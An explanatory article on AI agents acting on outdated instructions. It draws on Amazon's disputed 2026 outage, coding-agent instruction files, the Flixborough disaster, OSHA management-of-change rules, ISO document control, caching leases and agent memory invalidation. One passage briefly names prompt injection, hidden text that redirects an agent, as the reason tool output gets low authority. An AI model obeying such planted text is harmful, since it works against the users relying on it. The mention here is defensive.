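# AI agents acting on superseded instructions, and what management of change offers

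## What a superseded instruction is and how an agent comes to act on one

A superseded, or stale, instruction is one that was correct until the system changed or a newer instruction replaced it. The problem is familiar in chemical plants, where operators work from written procedures while engineers keep modifying the equipment the procedures describe. It now also arises with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or changing settings. An agent often works from a procedure, specification or instruction file that someone wrote before the latest change to the system.

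An AI tool can pick up superseded guidance from an outdated document, as a case from March 2026 shows. Amazon's retail website had several outages within about a week. Amazon later wrote that only one of them involved AI tools, and that in this one an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It also said that none of the outages involved AI-written code or AWS, its cloud business. According to Amazon, the underlying cause was that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. The company said it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

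Press reports from the same days give a different account, and Amazon disputes much of it. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the Financial Times cited internal papers that described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. A senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, reportedly planned to have senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times finding that the reference to generative AI had disappeared from a briefing document before the meeting of 10 March, and a CNBC report that Treadwell promised in his note "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced any new approval requirement and says that the Financial Times has corrected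 some of its first assertions. The disputed version still appears in the OECD's international incident monitor, where the AI-generated summary of the entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) blames AI-generated code and counts AWS among the services affected.

The two versions conflict over how many incidents involved AI and over the sign-off rule, but they overlap more than their tone suggests, because "Gen-AI assisted change" could cover an engineer who made a change by hand after asking a chatbot for advice. Amazon is the only source for the detail about the wiki, and the wording varies. Roytburg quotes the post as referring to "an agent", while Amazon's page has "an AI tool", so it is unclear how much the tool did by itself. Amazon has not identified the tool, the wiki page, the advice, the system or the outage. The disruption of 5 March lasted about six hours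 and drew about 22,000 user reports at its peak, according to Rooprai of Reuters. Amazon attributed it to a software code deployment and did not mention a wiki.

In Amazon's account, a person acted on advice that a model had drawn from an old wiki page. That person might have caught the error by opening the page, where a date or the name of a retired system can suggest that the text is out of date. The model's advice may include neither. An agent with access to the same system could have taken the step itself, without a person to check it.

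### How text reaches an agent

A model chooses each action based on its context, which is all the text it has at that moment. The software around the model assembles this text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and examines the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all built for programming. Text that can become outdated enters the context through instruction files, retrieved documents, memories from earlier sessions and tool output.

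An instruction file is a plain text file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which a team records how its project works and how the agent should behave. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, according to Anthropic's documentation. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, traced where the file's contents go. Claude Code places them in a user message directly after the system prompt, the standing text from the agent's maker, under a preface that ends "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, places AGENTS.md in the same kind of message, inside a tag named INSTRUCTIONS. The project's code, by contrast, enters the context only when the agent opens a file, and it arrives as tool output, the text an agent gets back from an action.

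Developers train models to rank these channels. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level, and the levels settle conflicts. Xu and Wu note that tool output has no authority of its own under OpenAI's rules. This is because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides text in a web page or file to redirect the agent. Researchers call the trained ranking the instruction hierarchy. As a side effect, when the code changes, an outdated line in the instruction file keeps the rank of an instruction, while the current code comes in as low-ranking tool output. Coding agents do tend to follow the outdated line when the two conflict.

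The channel through which an instruction reaches the model can depend on where its file is stored. Barbaste and colleagues found that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, merges its main instruction files at the start but delivers those in subdirectories through tool output. Hermes, an open-source agent, also appends subdirectory files to the results of tool calls. Identically worded instructions may therefore reach the model with different levels of authority.

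Retrieved documents are texts the agent looks up during the task, such as a wiki page or an operating procedure. The eleven systems search code for file names, symbols and strings of characters, not by similarity of meaning, and such a search matches an old copy as readily as the current one. A retrieved page normally counts as tool output and so has low authority, but a user who writes "carry out the procedure in this folder" gives it the user's own authority, whichever revision the folder holds.

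Memories are notes that a system keeps from one session to the next, and systems differ in who writes and who reviews them. In Codex CLI, a background process extracts notes from recent sessions, a second agent merges them into files, and the harness puts them into new sessions. In Gemini CLI, an agent searches finished sessions for reusable skills, but the proposed files stay in an inbox until the user applies them. Claude Code has an automatic memory that, in Anthropic's description, lets the model learn from the user's corrections. In OpenHands, an open-source agent, the harness prompts the model to write durable facts into AGENTS.md, according to Barbaste and colleagues. An observation from one session then reappears in a later one in a file that people use to give instructions.

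### Rules and descriptions

An instruction file can contain both rules and descriptions of the code, which go out of date in different ways. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule. Inspecting the code cannot show it to be false. If the last ten changes went in untested, people broke the rule, but it still stands. "Use print for messages" is also worded as an instruction, but Xu and Wu point out that it records how the code looked when someone wrote the line. If the team has since moved to logging, a more structured way for a program to report what it is doing, the description is now false, though it still reads as a command. An agent can check it by opening the existing modules. Some such descriptions concern correctness as well as style, such as whether a program stores money as whole cents or as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors.

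The usual advice on writing these files mixes commands with facts about the project. Anthropic recommends using CLAUDE.md for coding standards, workflows and project architecture, and suggests adding to it when the model makes the same mistake twice. A line added as a correction tends to be written as a command, even when it states a fact.

The wording of a line doesn't show which kind it is either. A team that has just decided to stop using print may write "use logging" on the first day, when every module still uses print. The line is then newer than the code, and an agent that "corrected" it to match the code would undo the decision. Anthropic's support pages advise leaving out "aspirational rules the team does not actually follow", which suggests that some teams write them. Rules can also be superseded, when someone with the authority to do so withdraws or replaces them. The evidence is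 then in a newer document or in somebody's memory, and an agent won't find it by inspecting the system.

### Four routes to a superseded instruction

The simplest way for an instruction to become superseded is for the system to change while the text stays the same. Xu and Wu cite a count of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. They also cite a survey of 356 public repositories, in which an automatic checker found that 23.0% had instruction files referring to code that no longer exists. Neither figure measures staleness exactly. An unedited file may still be right if the project hasn't changed either, and a checker that looks for missing names will miss an outdated instruction such as "use print for messages", because print still exists.

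Their individual cases are more informative, because the maintainers later corrected the files. At Supabase, a database company, developers moved the dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces. For the next 13 days, an agent instruction file still described the dashboard as using React 18 and directed agents to skip React 19 patterns. In the repository of Codex CLI itself, an AGENTS.md file directed agents for 24 days to update a document that developers had already deleted. Anthropic advises a quarterly skim to delete stale lines, because "outdated instructions are worse than none", but both errors could have appeared and been corrected between two such skims.

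In another route, somebody replaces the text but an old copy stays within the agent's reach. The copy may be a duplicate in another folder, a page that search still returns, or a note in memory that paraphrases the old version. In Hermes, this can happen within a single session. It loads its two small memory files as a frozen snapshot, so a correction written during the session reaches the disk but not the model's prompt. Barbaste and colleagues explain that changing the start of the prompt would discard stored computation that makes each further step cheaper. Amazon's wiki page could belong to this route or the first. Better retrieval would be the remedy if a newer page existed and the tool used the old one, but it would not have helped if nobody had written a newer page.

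A temporary instruction can stop applying without anyone editing or replacing it. "Do not restart the east server" may be right while a data transfer is running and wrong the next morning. The instruction lapses when the transfer ends, but its author often doesn't write that condition down because everyone present knows it. Agent memory makes the condition more likely to be lost, since an agent may store the instruction as a lasting preference without recording the transfer that prompted it.

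Finally, the system can change between reading and acting. An agent reads a configuration file, works on other parts of the task for an hour, and then writes a change that assumes the file is the same, although a colleague or a second agent has since edited it. Keeping documents up to date does not prevent this, because every document may have been accurate when the agent read it. Long sessions increase the time between reading and acting. When a conversation outgrows the model's context, seven of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined have a model summarise the earlier part, and the agent continues from the summary. OpenCode, one of the seven, instructs the summarising model to keep details that are still true and remove stale ones, but gives it no tools. The model can detect that a later message contradicts an earlier one, but it cannot check the files to see which details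 still hold.

### The tank

Suppose an agent controls the filling of a storage tank. Revision 7 of the operating procedure includes the step "fill the tank to 75%", which was safe when engineers wrote it, but a later modification lowered the safe limit to 65%. If the agent follows the step as written, it will fill the tank to ten percentage points over the limit. The level gauge may not reveal the problem, because it shows only the current level and not the limit.

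The step depends on 75% being within the tank's safe limit. A fact that must hold for a step to be safe or to work is called a precondition. The step itself is a command, so it can't be true or false, but the agent can check the precondition if it has access to a trustworthy record of the limit or some sign of the modification on the equipment.

What would have helped depends on how the agent got the wrong figure. Perhaps nobody revised the procedure after the modification, so revision 7 is still the official text and a search for a newer one will find nothing. Perhaps engineers issued revision 8 with the new figure, but the agent retrieved revision 7 from an old folder. The 75% may have been a temporary allowance for a week when a neighbouring tank was out of service. Or the procedure may have been correct when the agent read it at eight, but the crew completed the modification at nine and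 filling began at ten.

Industrial and software practice offer four ways to avoid acting on superseded instructions. The first is to require that anyone who modifies the tank also updates the procedure, which process-safety rules call management of change. The second is to mark current copies and withdraw old ones. An agent can also follow the document in force and stop when it does not fit the system, or check the system before acting. These approaches rest on different answers to three questions: whether organisations record changes reliably enough to depend on, whether agents notice a mismatch and then act differently, and whether the document or the system is wrong when they disagree.

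## Controlling the change so that the documents stay true

The case for management of change is that whoever modifies a system knows what is about to change and can delay the work until the procedures match. Otherwise, each human or agent who later reads an outdated procedure has to discover the change separately. In 1974, an uncontrolled modification at Flixborough, a chemical works in eastern England, removed a safety margin that the operators still relied on.

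### The Flixborough bypass

The works belonged to Nypro (UK) and made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. One section treated cyclohexane, a liquid comparable to petrol, with air in a row of six reactors at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is about one atmosphere). On the evening of 27 March 1974 staff found cyclohexane leaking from reactor 5, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the Court of Inquiry's report, describes the meeting that followed, where those present decided to remove reactor 5 for inspection, connect reactors 4 and 6 with a bypass pipe and restart. They treated the connection as a routine plumbing job. The works engineer had left early that year, and no mechanical engineer on site had the qualifications and authority to correct them.

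The openings were 28 inches wide, and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Because the two openings were at different heights, the fitters welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg and bolted it between two bellows, flexible sections that allow for expansion. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nypro's staff calculated whether the pipe could carry the flow and whether a straight pipe could withstand the working pressure, but they made no calculation for the bent one. They did not consult the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which ruled out using two bellows out of line without adequate support.

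The missing calculation is short. Pressure P on an area A produces a thrust PA at each end of the assembly. If the two ends are out of line by a distance 2e and the centres of the bellows are 2L apart, the thrusts tend to turn the assembly, and each bellows must resist a sideways force F = PAe/L. The Court put the thrust at about 38 tonnes and the sideways force at about 2.8 tonnes, on bellows that should carry no sideways force.

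After fitting the pipe, the staff raised the pressure to 9 kg/cm² to look for leaks. The reactors' safety valves were set to open at 11 kg/cm². A strength test under the British Standard would have gone above that pressure. The Court believed such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster. The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April.

The bypass made an existing operating practice unsafe. During start-up, at least one technician let the pressure climb to 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² and then vented the excess. The Court saw no danger in this in the plant as originally designed, because the safety valves would open before the pressure could do harm. With the bypass in place, the pipe could fail before the valves opened. Experiments after the disaster found that the bellows could buckle at pressures near the normal working level. At 160°C, the chance that the pipe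 would then fold and tear loose was low at 9.1 kg/cm², about even at 9.7 and high at 10.4, all below the safety-valve setting.

At 4.53 pm on 1 June, during another start-up, the bypass gave way. The escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room, and injuring 36. The explosion destroyed the instrument records, so the Court had to infer the final pressure, and it thought 9.2 kg/cm² or slightly more was quite possible. Based on the experimental figures, the bypass was unlikely to fail at that pressure, but the Court found the only rival theory, that a nearby 8-inch pipe had ruptured first, far less likely. It did not blame the control room staff.

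The operators could hardly have found the problem by looking. The bypass ran for two months, and several witnesses often glanced at it. One noticed that the pipe seemed to lift slightly off its supports under pressure, but nobody saw anything wrong. This is the strongest argument for acting when a change is made, because only the people who fitted the bypass had an occasion to ask what pressure it could stand.

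Flixborough is better evidence for engineering review than for paperwork. Nobody at Nypro knew the modified plant's safe pressure limit, so an order to update the procedures would not have supplied it. The Court noted that existing knowledge was not enough to estimate reliably when such an assembly would become unstable. Still, anyone required to write down a safe pressure would have needed a calculation, a test or the manufacturer's guide, and either the test or the guide would have been enough to stop the restart. The Court concluded that a well-designed plant had suffered "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications "to the same standards as the original plant". It also wanted a competent person to inspect and test any pressure system containing hazardous materials after a significant modification, before anyone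 used it again.

### What the US rule requires

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has turned this kind of control into a legal duty. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, or 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992. It covers processes that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, as well as most that hold 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities where these affect a covered process. Before any such change, they have to address five matters:

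1. the technical basis, meaning the engineering reason for the change and the grounds for thinking it will work;
2. its impact on safety and health;
3. the modifications it requires to operating procedures;
4. the time period for which it is necessary;
5. the authorisation it needs.

An employer must then inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, including maintenance staff and contractors, before the process or the affected part of it starts up. If the change alters the process safety information, the employer must update it. This information is the plant's technical record, which includes its diagrams, materials, relief valve design and, most relevant here, safe upper and lower limits. The employer must also update any operating procedures that the change alters, and these have to be consistent with the record.

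If the modification is significant enough to change the process safety information, the employer then carries out a pre-startup safety review, which is a second chance to catch a forgotten procedure. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the employer confirms that the equipment matches its design specification, that procedures are in place and adequate, that training is complete and that the modification has met the management-of-change requirements.

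Other duties recur on a schedule, whether or not anything has changed. Employers must review operating procedures as often as necessary to keep them in line with current practice, and certify once a year that they are current and accurate. They must audit their compliance with the whole rule at least every three years. At least every five years, a team must update and revalidate the process hazard analysis, the study of what could go wrong, so that it matches the current plant. By then, a long run of small modifications, each acceptable by itself, may have changed the hazards in a way that no single review considered.

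Employers must consider changes to procedures before they modify the plant, but the clause requiring them to update the written procedures sets no deadline of its own. The pre-startup review sets a deadline only for modifications that alter the technical record. If a modification changes a working step but not that record, the next fixed date for catching the outdated procedure is the annual certification.

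### Replacements in kind and temporary changes

The rule does not require management of change for a replacement in kind, which OSHA defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Without this exemption, a plant would need a review for every worn gasket. Because the test is the specification rather than how similar the parts look, a pump from a different maker can qualify, and one of the same make may not if its pressure rating differs. The Flixborough bypass could not have qualified, because it put a bent pipe where a reactor had stood.

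The exemption works only as well as the specification. If a valve's specification gives its size and pressure rating but not how fast it closes, a faster valve counts as a replacement in kind, even though an operating procedure may contain a waiting time that depended on the slower one. Software has the same problem. Restoring a failed server from the same image is roughly equivalent to a replacement in kind, but Supabase's move to React 19 was not, because its agents' instruction file gave directions specific to the old version. A minor library update falls between these cases when it keeps every documented function but changes some behaviour that an instruction assumes. A team that exempts such updates should also check whether any instruction depends on the changed behaviour.

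A temporary change needs the same five considerations as a permanent one, even if it is a pipe that will be in place for two days, and the rule sets no maximum duration. Employers must state the time period because the safety case for a temporary change often holds only for a limited time. Engineers may accept a makeshift connection for a week because an extra operator will be watching it, or because it cannot corrode much in that time. After the week, those reasons no longer apply, so the plant should return to its original state or somebody should review the extension as a new decision.

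A temporary change can produce superseded instructions twice, first when it begins and the normal procedure stops applying, and again when it ends and the temporary one does. Writing an expiry into the temporary instruction deals with the second case if the expiry names an event as well as a date. "Fill to 75% while the neighbouring tank is out of service, and no later than 14 June" is better than a date alone, because the tank may return to service early. An agent can check the date against a clock, but somebody has to tell it when the tank is back or give it a way to find out.

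### Amendments in 2025 and 2026

OSHA's rule was last amended in February 2013, according to the amendment history on its page. The agency has been considering a revision, but J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reports that OSHA moved it to the list of long-term actions in September 2025. Orr & Reno's *OSHA regulatory agenda 2026* reports that the revision was still on that list in 2026, which means OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action on it within 12 months.

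The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule on accidental releases to the air, which covers management of change in 40 CFR 68.75. That section is part of the requirements for what the EPA calls Program 3 processes. The agency based these requirements on OSHA's rule in 1996, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. On 24 February 2026, the EPA proposed removing or loosening many of the additions it had made in 2024. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would amend the neighbouring sections on safety information, hazard analysis, operating procedures and audits, but not 68.75.

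EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the proposal adds that the agency would keep the words "up to date" in the requirement for process safety information. The proposal would drop the 2024 provisions on employees' authority to stop work in Program 3 processes. EPA had expected to issue a final rule in late 2026, and Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 7 August.

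### The tank under management of change

The tank from the previous section shows how the duties fit together. The OSHA rule exempts some unpressurised tanks of flammable liquid, so we assume this one holds enough of a listed toxic chemical for the rule to apply. Engineers want to connect a new vapour line partway up the tank wall. Liquid could enter the line if the tank is more than 65% full, so the old fill level of 75% will no longer be safe. The new connection is not in the tank's design specification, so this is not a replacement in kind.

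The engineer who proposes the line first explains its technical basis, including the calculation that gives 65%. The safety assessment considers what would happen if liquid got into the line. For the section on procedures, the engineer has to find every text that contains the old figure. Revision 7 of the operating procedure is the obvious one, but an alarm setting, a shift checklist, a training slide and the agent's instruction file may contain it too. The request describes the line as permanent, and a named manager authorises the change.

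The crew then does the work with the tank out of service. Before the tank returns to use, the engineers enter 65% in the plant's technical record as the safe upper limit and issue revision 8 of the procedure. Supervisors tell the operators and the maintenance crew about the new limit and train them on it. For the agent, the equivalent is to end any running session and start a new one that loads revision 8. Otherwise, an agent that had read revision 7 before the work finished would still fill the tank to 75%.

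Because the modification changed a safe limit, the tank also needs a pre-startup safety review. The reviewer compares the new connection with its drawing, reads the fill step in the procedure and checks the training records. If the engineer forgot to update the procedure, the reviewer should find the old instruction, "fill the tank to 75%", while the tank is still empty. If the reviewer misses it, the next scheduled check is the annual certification, and by then an agent that fills the tank every day could have overfilled it more than 300 times.

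The procedure deals with most of the ways the agent could have got the wrong figure. It ensures that revision 8 exists, sets when a temporary allowance ends, and keeps the tank out of use until everyone who works from the old text has the new one. It helps less with a forgotten copy of revision 7 in an old folder, because an engineer can correct only the copies found in the search.

### Counterparts for agents

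The OSHA rule protects employees from chemical releases and does not cover software agents. The right-hand column below is therefore an analogy, with no legal standing. It rests on the principle that a change stays open until someone has corrected every instruction an agent can retrieve.

| Duty under the OSHA rule | Counterpart for agents (analogy) |
|---|---|
| State the technical basis and the safety impact | List the facts that will stop being true, such as a limit, a file path or a library version, and what an agent could damage by relying on them |
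| Identify changes to operating procedures beforehand | Search instruction files, retrievable documents and stored memories for those facts |
| Set the necessary time period | Give each temporary instruction an end date, an end event and an owner |
| Authorise the change | Let a reviewer hold it until the corrections are ready |
| Inform and train affected staff before start-up | Restart running agents, or make them reload their instructions, before they act on the changed system |
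| Update safety information and procedures | Correct the instructions in the same commit as the code, or before the new configuration takes effect |
| Carry out a pre-startup safety review | Have a fresh agent look up the changed fact and confirm that it retrieves the new value |
| Certify procedures every year | Have an owner sign and date each instruction file, at intervals that match how fast the project changes |
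| Revalidate the hazard analysis every five years | Compare the whole body of instructions with the running system from time to time |
| Exempt replacements in kind | Skip the review if the new part meets its specification and no instruction depends on the difference |

The analogy is weakest for training. An operator who has learned the new fill level usually remembers it on the next shift. A correction given to an agent in one session does not carry over to the next unless it is saved to a file or a stored memory. The documents therefore matter more for agents than for people, who can sometimes make up for an outdated procedure with what a colleague told them. One advantage is that correcting a shared instruction file in effect retrains every agent that later loads it.

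Part of this machinery already exists. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a multiplayer simulation of about 108,000 lines of code, which a single developer built in 70 days of part-time work, using Claude Code to write all of it. The project also has about 26,200 lines of text for agents, including 34 documents, most of which specify a single subsystem. The main failure was outdated specifications, which at least twice led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. Once, a document on combat still referred to data fields that the project had replaced, and the agent routed the damage calculations through the old path. The code looked correct, and the error was found only in testing.

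To catch such cases, Vasilopoulos wrote a drift detector, a script that runs at the start of each session. It reads the recent commits (changes recorded in the version-control system Git) and uses a map of the project to work out which subsystem each changed file belongs to. If a subsystem's code has changed but its specification has not, the script warns the agent, in its context, that the specification may be out of date before the agent starts to rely on it.

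Vasilopoulos did not measure the detector's accuracy, but its design suggests some likely errors. It compares only which files changed, not their contents. A developer who tidies the code without altering its behaviour will trigger a warning, while one who corrects a spelling mistake in the specification may suppress a justified warning. The detector also cannot check a code file that is missing from the map or has no specification. The project had at least one subsystem without a specification, which was discovered when a search for its documentation returned nothing. Nor can the detector see changes made outside Git, such as a new server setting.

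The detector also works later than management of change would, because it issues a warning only after the new code is in the project and the specification is wrong. Running the same comparison when a developer submits a change would bring it closer to the OSHA rule. The change would then wait until somebody had updated the specification or stated that it needed no update. This would protect agents already at work as well as those starting a new session, though a developer in a hurry could still tick "no update needed" without checking.

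### When the system changes every day

A software team may make dozens of changes a day. If each one needed a written technical basis and a manager's signature, the team would slow down, and people would have a reason to combine unrelated changes or fill in the form without thinking. Completing the forms would then not make the instructions any more accurate.

The main reply is that effort can vary with risk. The OSHA rule already allows this in places. A hazard analysis must be appropriate to the complexity of the process, and a pre-startup review is necessary only for modifications that change the safety information. The Flixborough inquiry accepted the same principle when it agreed with a union's safety adviser that nobody can eliminate hazard entirely, and that it is necessary "to concentrate resources on those risks which exceed a specific value". But neither source goes as far as a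 software team would need. The OSHA rule requires the same five considerations for every change except a replacement in kind, with no short form for small changes.

Keeping instructions current can take little time. Vasilopoulos usually updated a specification in the same session as the code, with one or two prompts to the agent, which added about five minutes. A review of all the documents every two weeks took another 30 to 45 minutes. The total was one or two hours a week, in a project that averaged about 28 sessions a week. The most used specification described how the game saves data. Agents consulted it in 74 sessions, and no bugs in saving appeared over those four weeks. The project had no comparison group, so the specification may not be the reason. The time estimate also comes from one person who made every decision about the project and so knew of every change. A team would need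 extra time to find out whose documents a change affects.

Scaling to risk requires somebody to decide which changes are minor, and this problem caused the Flixborough disaster. The managers there thought they were dealing with plumbing, but how hard the job seemed was a poor guide to what it could do to the plant. A team can rely less on impressions by sorting changes by two easily checked facts: whether the change alters a safety limit, a permission or a command that deletes data, and whether any instruction mentions the thing being changed. A program can easily search for such mentions whenever a change is submitted.

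Under such a scheme, a developer who replaces print statements with logging only has to correct one line in the instruction file. An engineer who lowers a tank's safe limit goes through the full procedure, even if the physical work takes ten minutes. The "controlled friction" reported at Amazon would be another example of matching the procedure to the risk. If nobody knows what depends on a change, the team should treat it as high-risk until somebody finds out.

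## Marking current copies and withdrawing old ones

Management of change cannot correct a copy that nobody finds, such as revision 7 of the tank procedure in an old folder. Versioning should let anyone who reads such a copy tell whether the instruction is still in force, either from a mark on the copy or by checking its source. An agent can do this by comparing two labels, which is much easier than judging whether 75% is still safe because it doesn't require understanding the tank.

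### Document control

In industry this practice is called document control. It means approving, numbering, issuing and withdrawing documents so that people use only current ones. The usual requirements are in two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 9001 for quality management in any organisation and ISO 13485 for medical devices.

ISO 13485 is the more specific of the two. ISO's *Medical devices* (2016), its catalogue entry, shows that ISO confirmed the 2016 edition in October 2025, so that text is still in force. Since February 2026 the US rules on quality systems for device makers have also incorporated it. BIS's *IS/ISO 13485:2016*, the Indian edition of the same text, requires a written procedure for controlling documents. Among other things, the organisation must:

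- approve each document before issuing it, and again after updating it;
- identify the current revision and the changes made;
- make the relevant version available wherever people use it;
- prevent the unintended use of obsolete documents, and mark them as obsolete.

The original approver or someone else with access to the background information must review each change. A coding agent that writes its own observations into AGENTS.md, as OpenHands prompts its model to do, would not meet this requirement unless a person reviewed the edit.

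The revision mark can be a letter or a number, according to *ISO 13485 Document Control*, a guide from the consultancy I3CGlobal. The mark alone does not show that a copy is out of date, because a copy marked "Revision 7" still looks the same after revision 8 appears. The reader also needs a register of current revisions or a stamp on the old copy.

Many organisations add an effective date because approval often comes before the change itself. Suppose a manager approves revision 8 on Monday, but the crew doesn't finish work on the tank until Thursday. Filling to 65% before Thursday would do no harm, but a step that uses the new vapour line could if nobody has connected the line yet. An agent should look for the revision in effect rather than the one with the highest number.

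ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to keep at least one copy of an obsolete document for at least the lifetime of the devices they made under it, so that an investigator can later find out which instructions applied. A withdrawn document must therefore be hard to use by mistake but still possible to find. Grand Avenue, a software vendor, does this by having searches return only documents with the status "Effective" unless the user asks for others, and by displaying a red warning on superseded revisions. The search filter would also protect an agent that searches through the same system, but the warning might not, because an agent that opens the downloaded file may never receive what the web page displayed around it. Putting the status in the text of the document, next to the instruction, would be safer.

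ISO (2026) launched a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026 to replace the 2015 edition. The 2015 text, reproduced in *Documented Information as per ISO 9001:2015* (2019), calls for organisations to identify documents (for example by title, date or reference number), approve them, and control changes (for example through version control). According to ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*, the new edition keeps the core framework. LRQA's *ISO 9001:2026*, a certifier's guide to the draft, highlights a requirement to evaluate the purpose, impact, resources and effectiveness of a change before making it. LRQA presents this as new, although the 2015 edition already had a clause on planning changes.

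The changeover shows that an old edition can stay in use after a new one is published. Global ACI, which coordinates the bodies that accredit certifiers, has set a three-year transition period. Certifiers do not have to use the 2026 edition for all new certificates until 31 March 2028. Until then, an agent preparing an audit has to find out which edition the audit is for and cannot rely on a label reading "latest edition".

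### Expiry, leases and revalidation

The same problem arises whenever a computer keeps a local copy of something that may change at its source. Engineers have several ways to decide whether such a copy is still usable. Each could apply to an agent that read revision 7 at eight, before the crew finished the modification at nine and filling began at ten.

The simplest method is an expiry time. The source sends the document with a lifetime, and the reader may use its copy for that long without checking again. If the tank procedure has a lifetime of four hours, the agent will use revision 7 at ten and overfill the tank. If the lifetime is 30 minutes, the agent will fetch the procedure again in time, but it will also fetch it repeatedly on days when nothing has changed. Whoever sets the lifetime has to guess how soon the next change will come.

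In their 1989 paper on leases, Cary Gray and David Cheriton replaced the guess with a guarantee. A lease lets a computer rely on its copy of a shared server's file for a fixed term, during which the server will not change the file without the leaseholder's approval. If the leaseholder has crashed and cannot reply, the server waits for the term to end before making the change. A failure therefore delays the change rather than causing the computer to use old data, and short terms keep the delay small. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases also performed well in V, an experimental operating system.

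With a lease, engineers could not put revision 8 for the tank into effect until the agent had given up revision 7 or its lease on that revision had expired. This resembles OSHA's requirement to inform staff before start-up. The lease protects the agent only if the crew also waits for it to end before changing the tank. The harness would have to check whether the lease had expired before each action, since a model does not track time between steps.

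Web browsers commonly use revalidation, in which the reader asks the source whether its copy is still current. The exchange for the tank would go like this:

1. At eight the agent's software requests the procedure. The server returns revision 7 with a tag, "rev7". HTTP, the protocol of the web, calls this an entity tag, or ETag.
2. At ten, just before filling, the software requests the procedure again and includes the tag, in effect asking for the text only if it no longer matches "rev7".
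3. If revision 7 is still current, the server answers with code 304, "Not Modified", and sends no text.
4. If revision 8 has taken effect, the server answers with code 200, the full new text and the tag "rev8".

A check that finds no change requires only a short message, but the designer still has to decide what happens if the server does not answer. A browser may show an old page with little harm, but an agent about to fill a tank should stop. A browser also replaces the old copy with the new one, whereas in an agent's context the new text usually arrives below the old, and both remain unless the harness removes revision 7 or marks it as superseded.

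| Method | What happens at ten | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry after four hours | The agent uses revision 7 | Almost none until the copy expires | Any revision issued before expiry |
| Lease | Revision 8 takes effect only after the agent gives up revision 7 or the lease ends | The server tracks leaseholders, and engineers may have to wait | Work on the tank that does not wait for the lease |
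| Revalidation before use | The agent receives revision 8 | One exchange for every use, and a server that must be reachable | A revision issued between the check and the action |

Expiry and revalidation also work together. A web server can give a page a lifetime and have the browser revalidate it afterwards. A team could let an agent rely on a style guide for a week but require it to revalidate a safety limit before every use.

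### Withdrawing what depends on a withdrawn fact

These methods protect a document but not the conclusions already drawn from it. Suppose the tank holds 10,000 litres, and an agent has used the 75% limit to calculate a full batch of 7,500 litres and arranged deliveries of that size. Replacing 75% with 65% in its memory corrects the limit, but the next delivery will still be 1,000 litres too large. A search for the old limit will not find the batch size or the delivery order, because neither contains the figure 75%.

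Jon Doyle's 1979 paper *A Truth Maintenance System* described a remedy. Doyle's program stored each belief with its justifications, the other beliefs it rested on. When a belief lost its support, the program followed these links and withdrew whatever no longer had a valid justification. It kept any conclusion that had a second, independent justification. For example, the delivery size could stay if it also matched the capacity of the only available lorry.

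Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this idea to the memories of AI agents. The name stands for Provenance-Aware Cascading Memory Invalidation. Invalidation means marking a stored copy or memory as no longer fit to act on. PACMI gives each memory one of four states:

- active, if it can support current decisions;
- needs verification, if something it rests on has changed;
- historical only, if it is mainly useful for questions about the past;
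- superseded, if newer evidence has replaced it.

When new evidence arrives, PACMI selects up to six existing memories that it might affect. A language model classifies how the evidence relates to each one, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated, and fixed rules then correct the classifications. A memory that the evidence updates becomes superseded. PACMI then follows the links outwards from that memory. A memory that the superseded one supports becomes "needs verification", and one that used the result becomes "historical only". If several paths reach the same memory, PACMI gives it the state furthest from active.

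In the tank example, PACMI would mark the 75% limit as superseded, the batch size as needing verification and the delivery order as historical only. A note that the neighbouring tank has a limit of 75% would stay active, because no link connects it to the changed limit. A system that withdrew memories by similarity of wording might remove that note. PACMI has no exception like Doyle's for a conclusion that another good reason supports, so the delivery order would lose its active status even if the lorry still justified it.

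When PACMI retrieves memories for a question about the present, it ranks active ones higher and superseded ones lower, but keeps the original text of both. A premise check also looks for outdated assumptions in the question itself. For example, if someone asks how long it takes to fill the tank to 75%, the answering model receives both the old limit and the new one.

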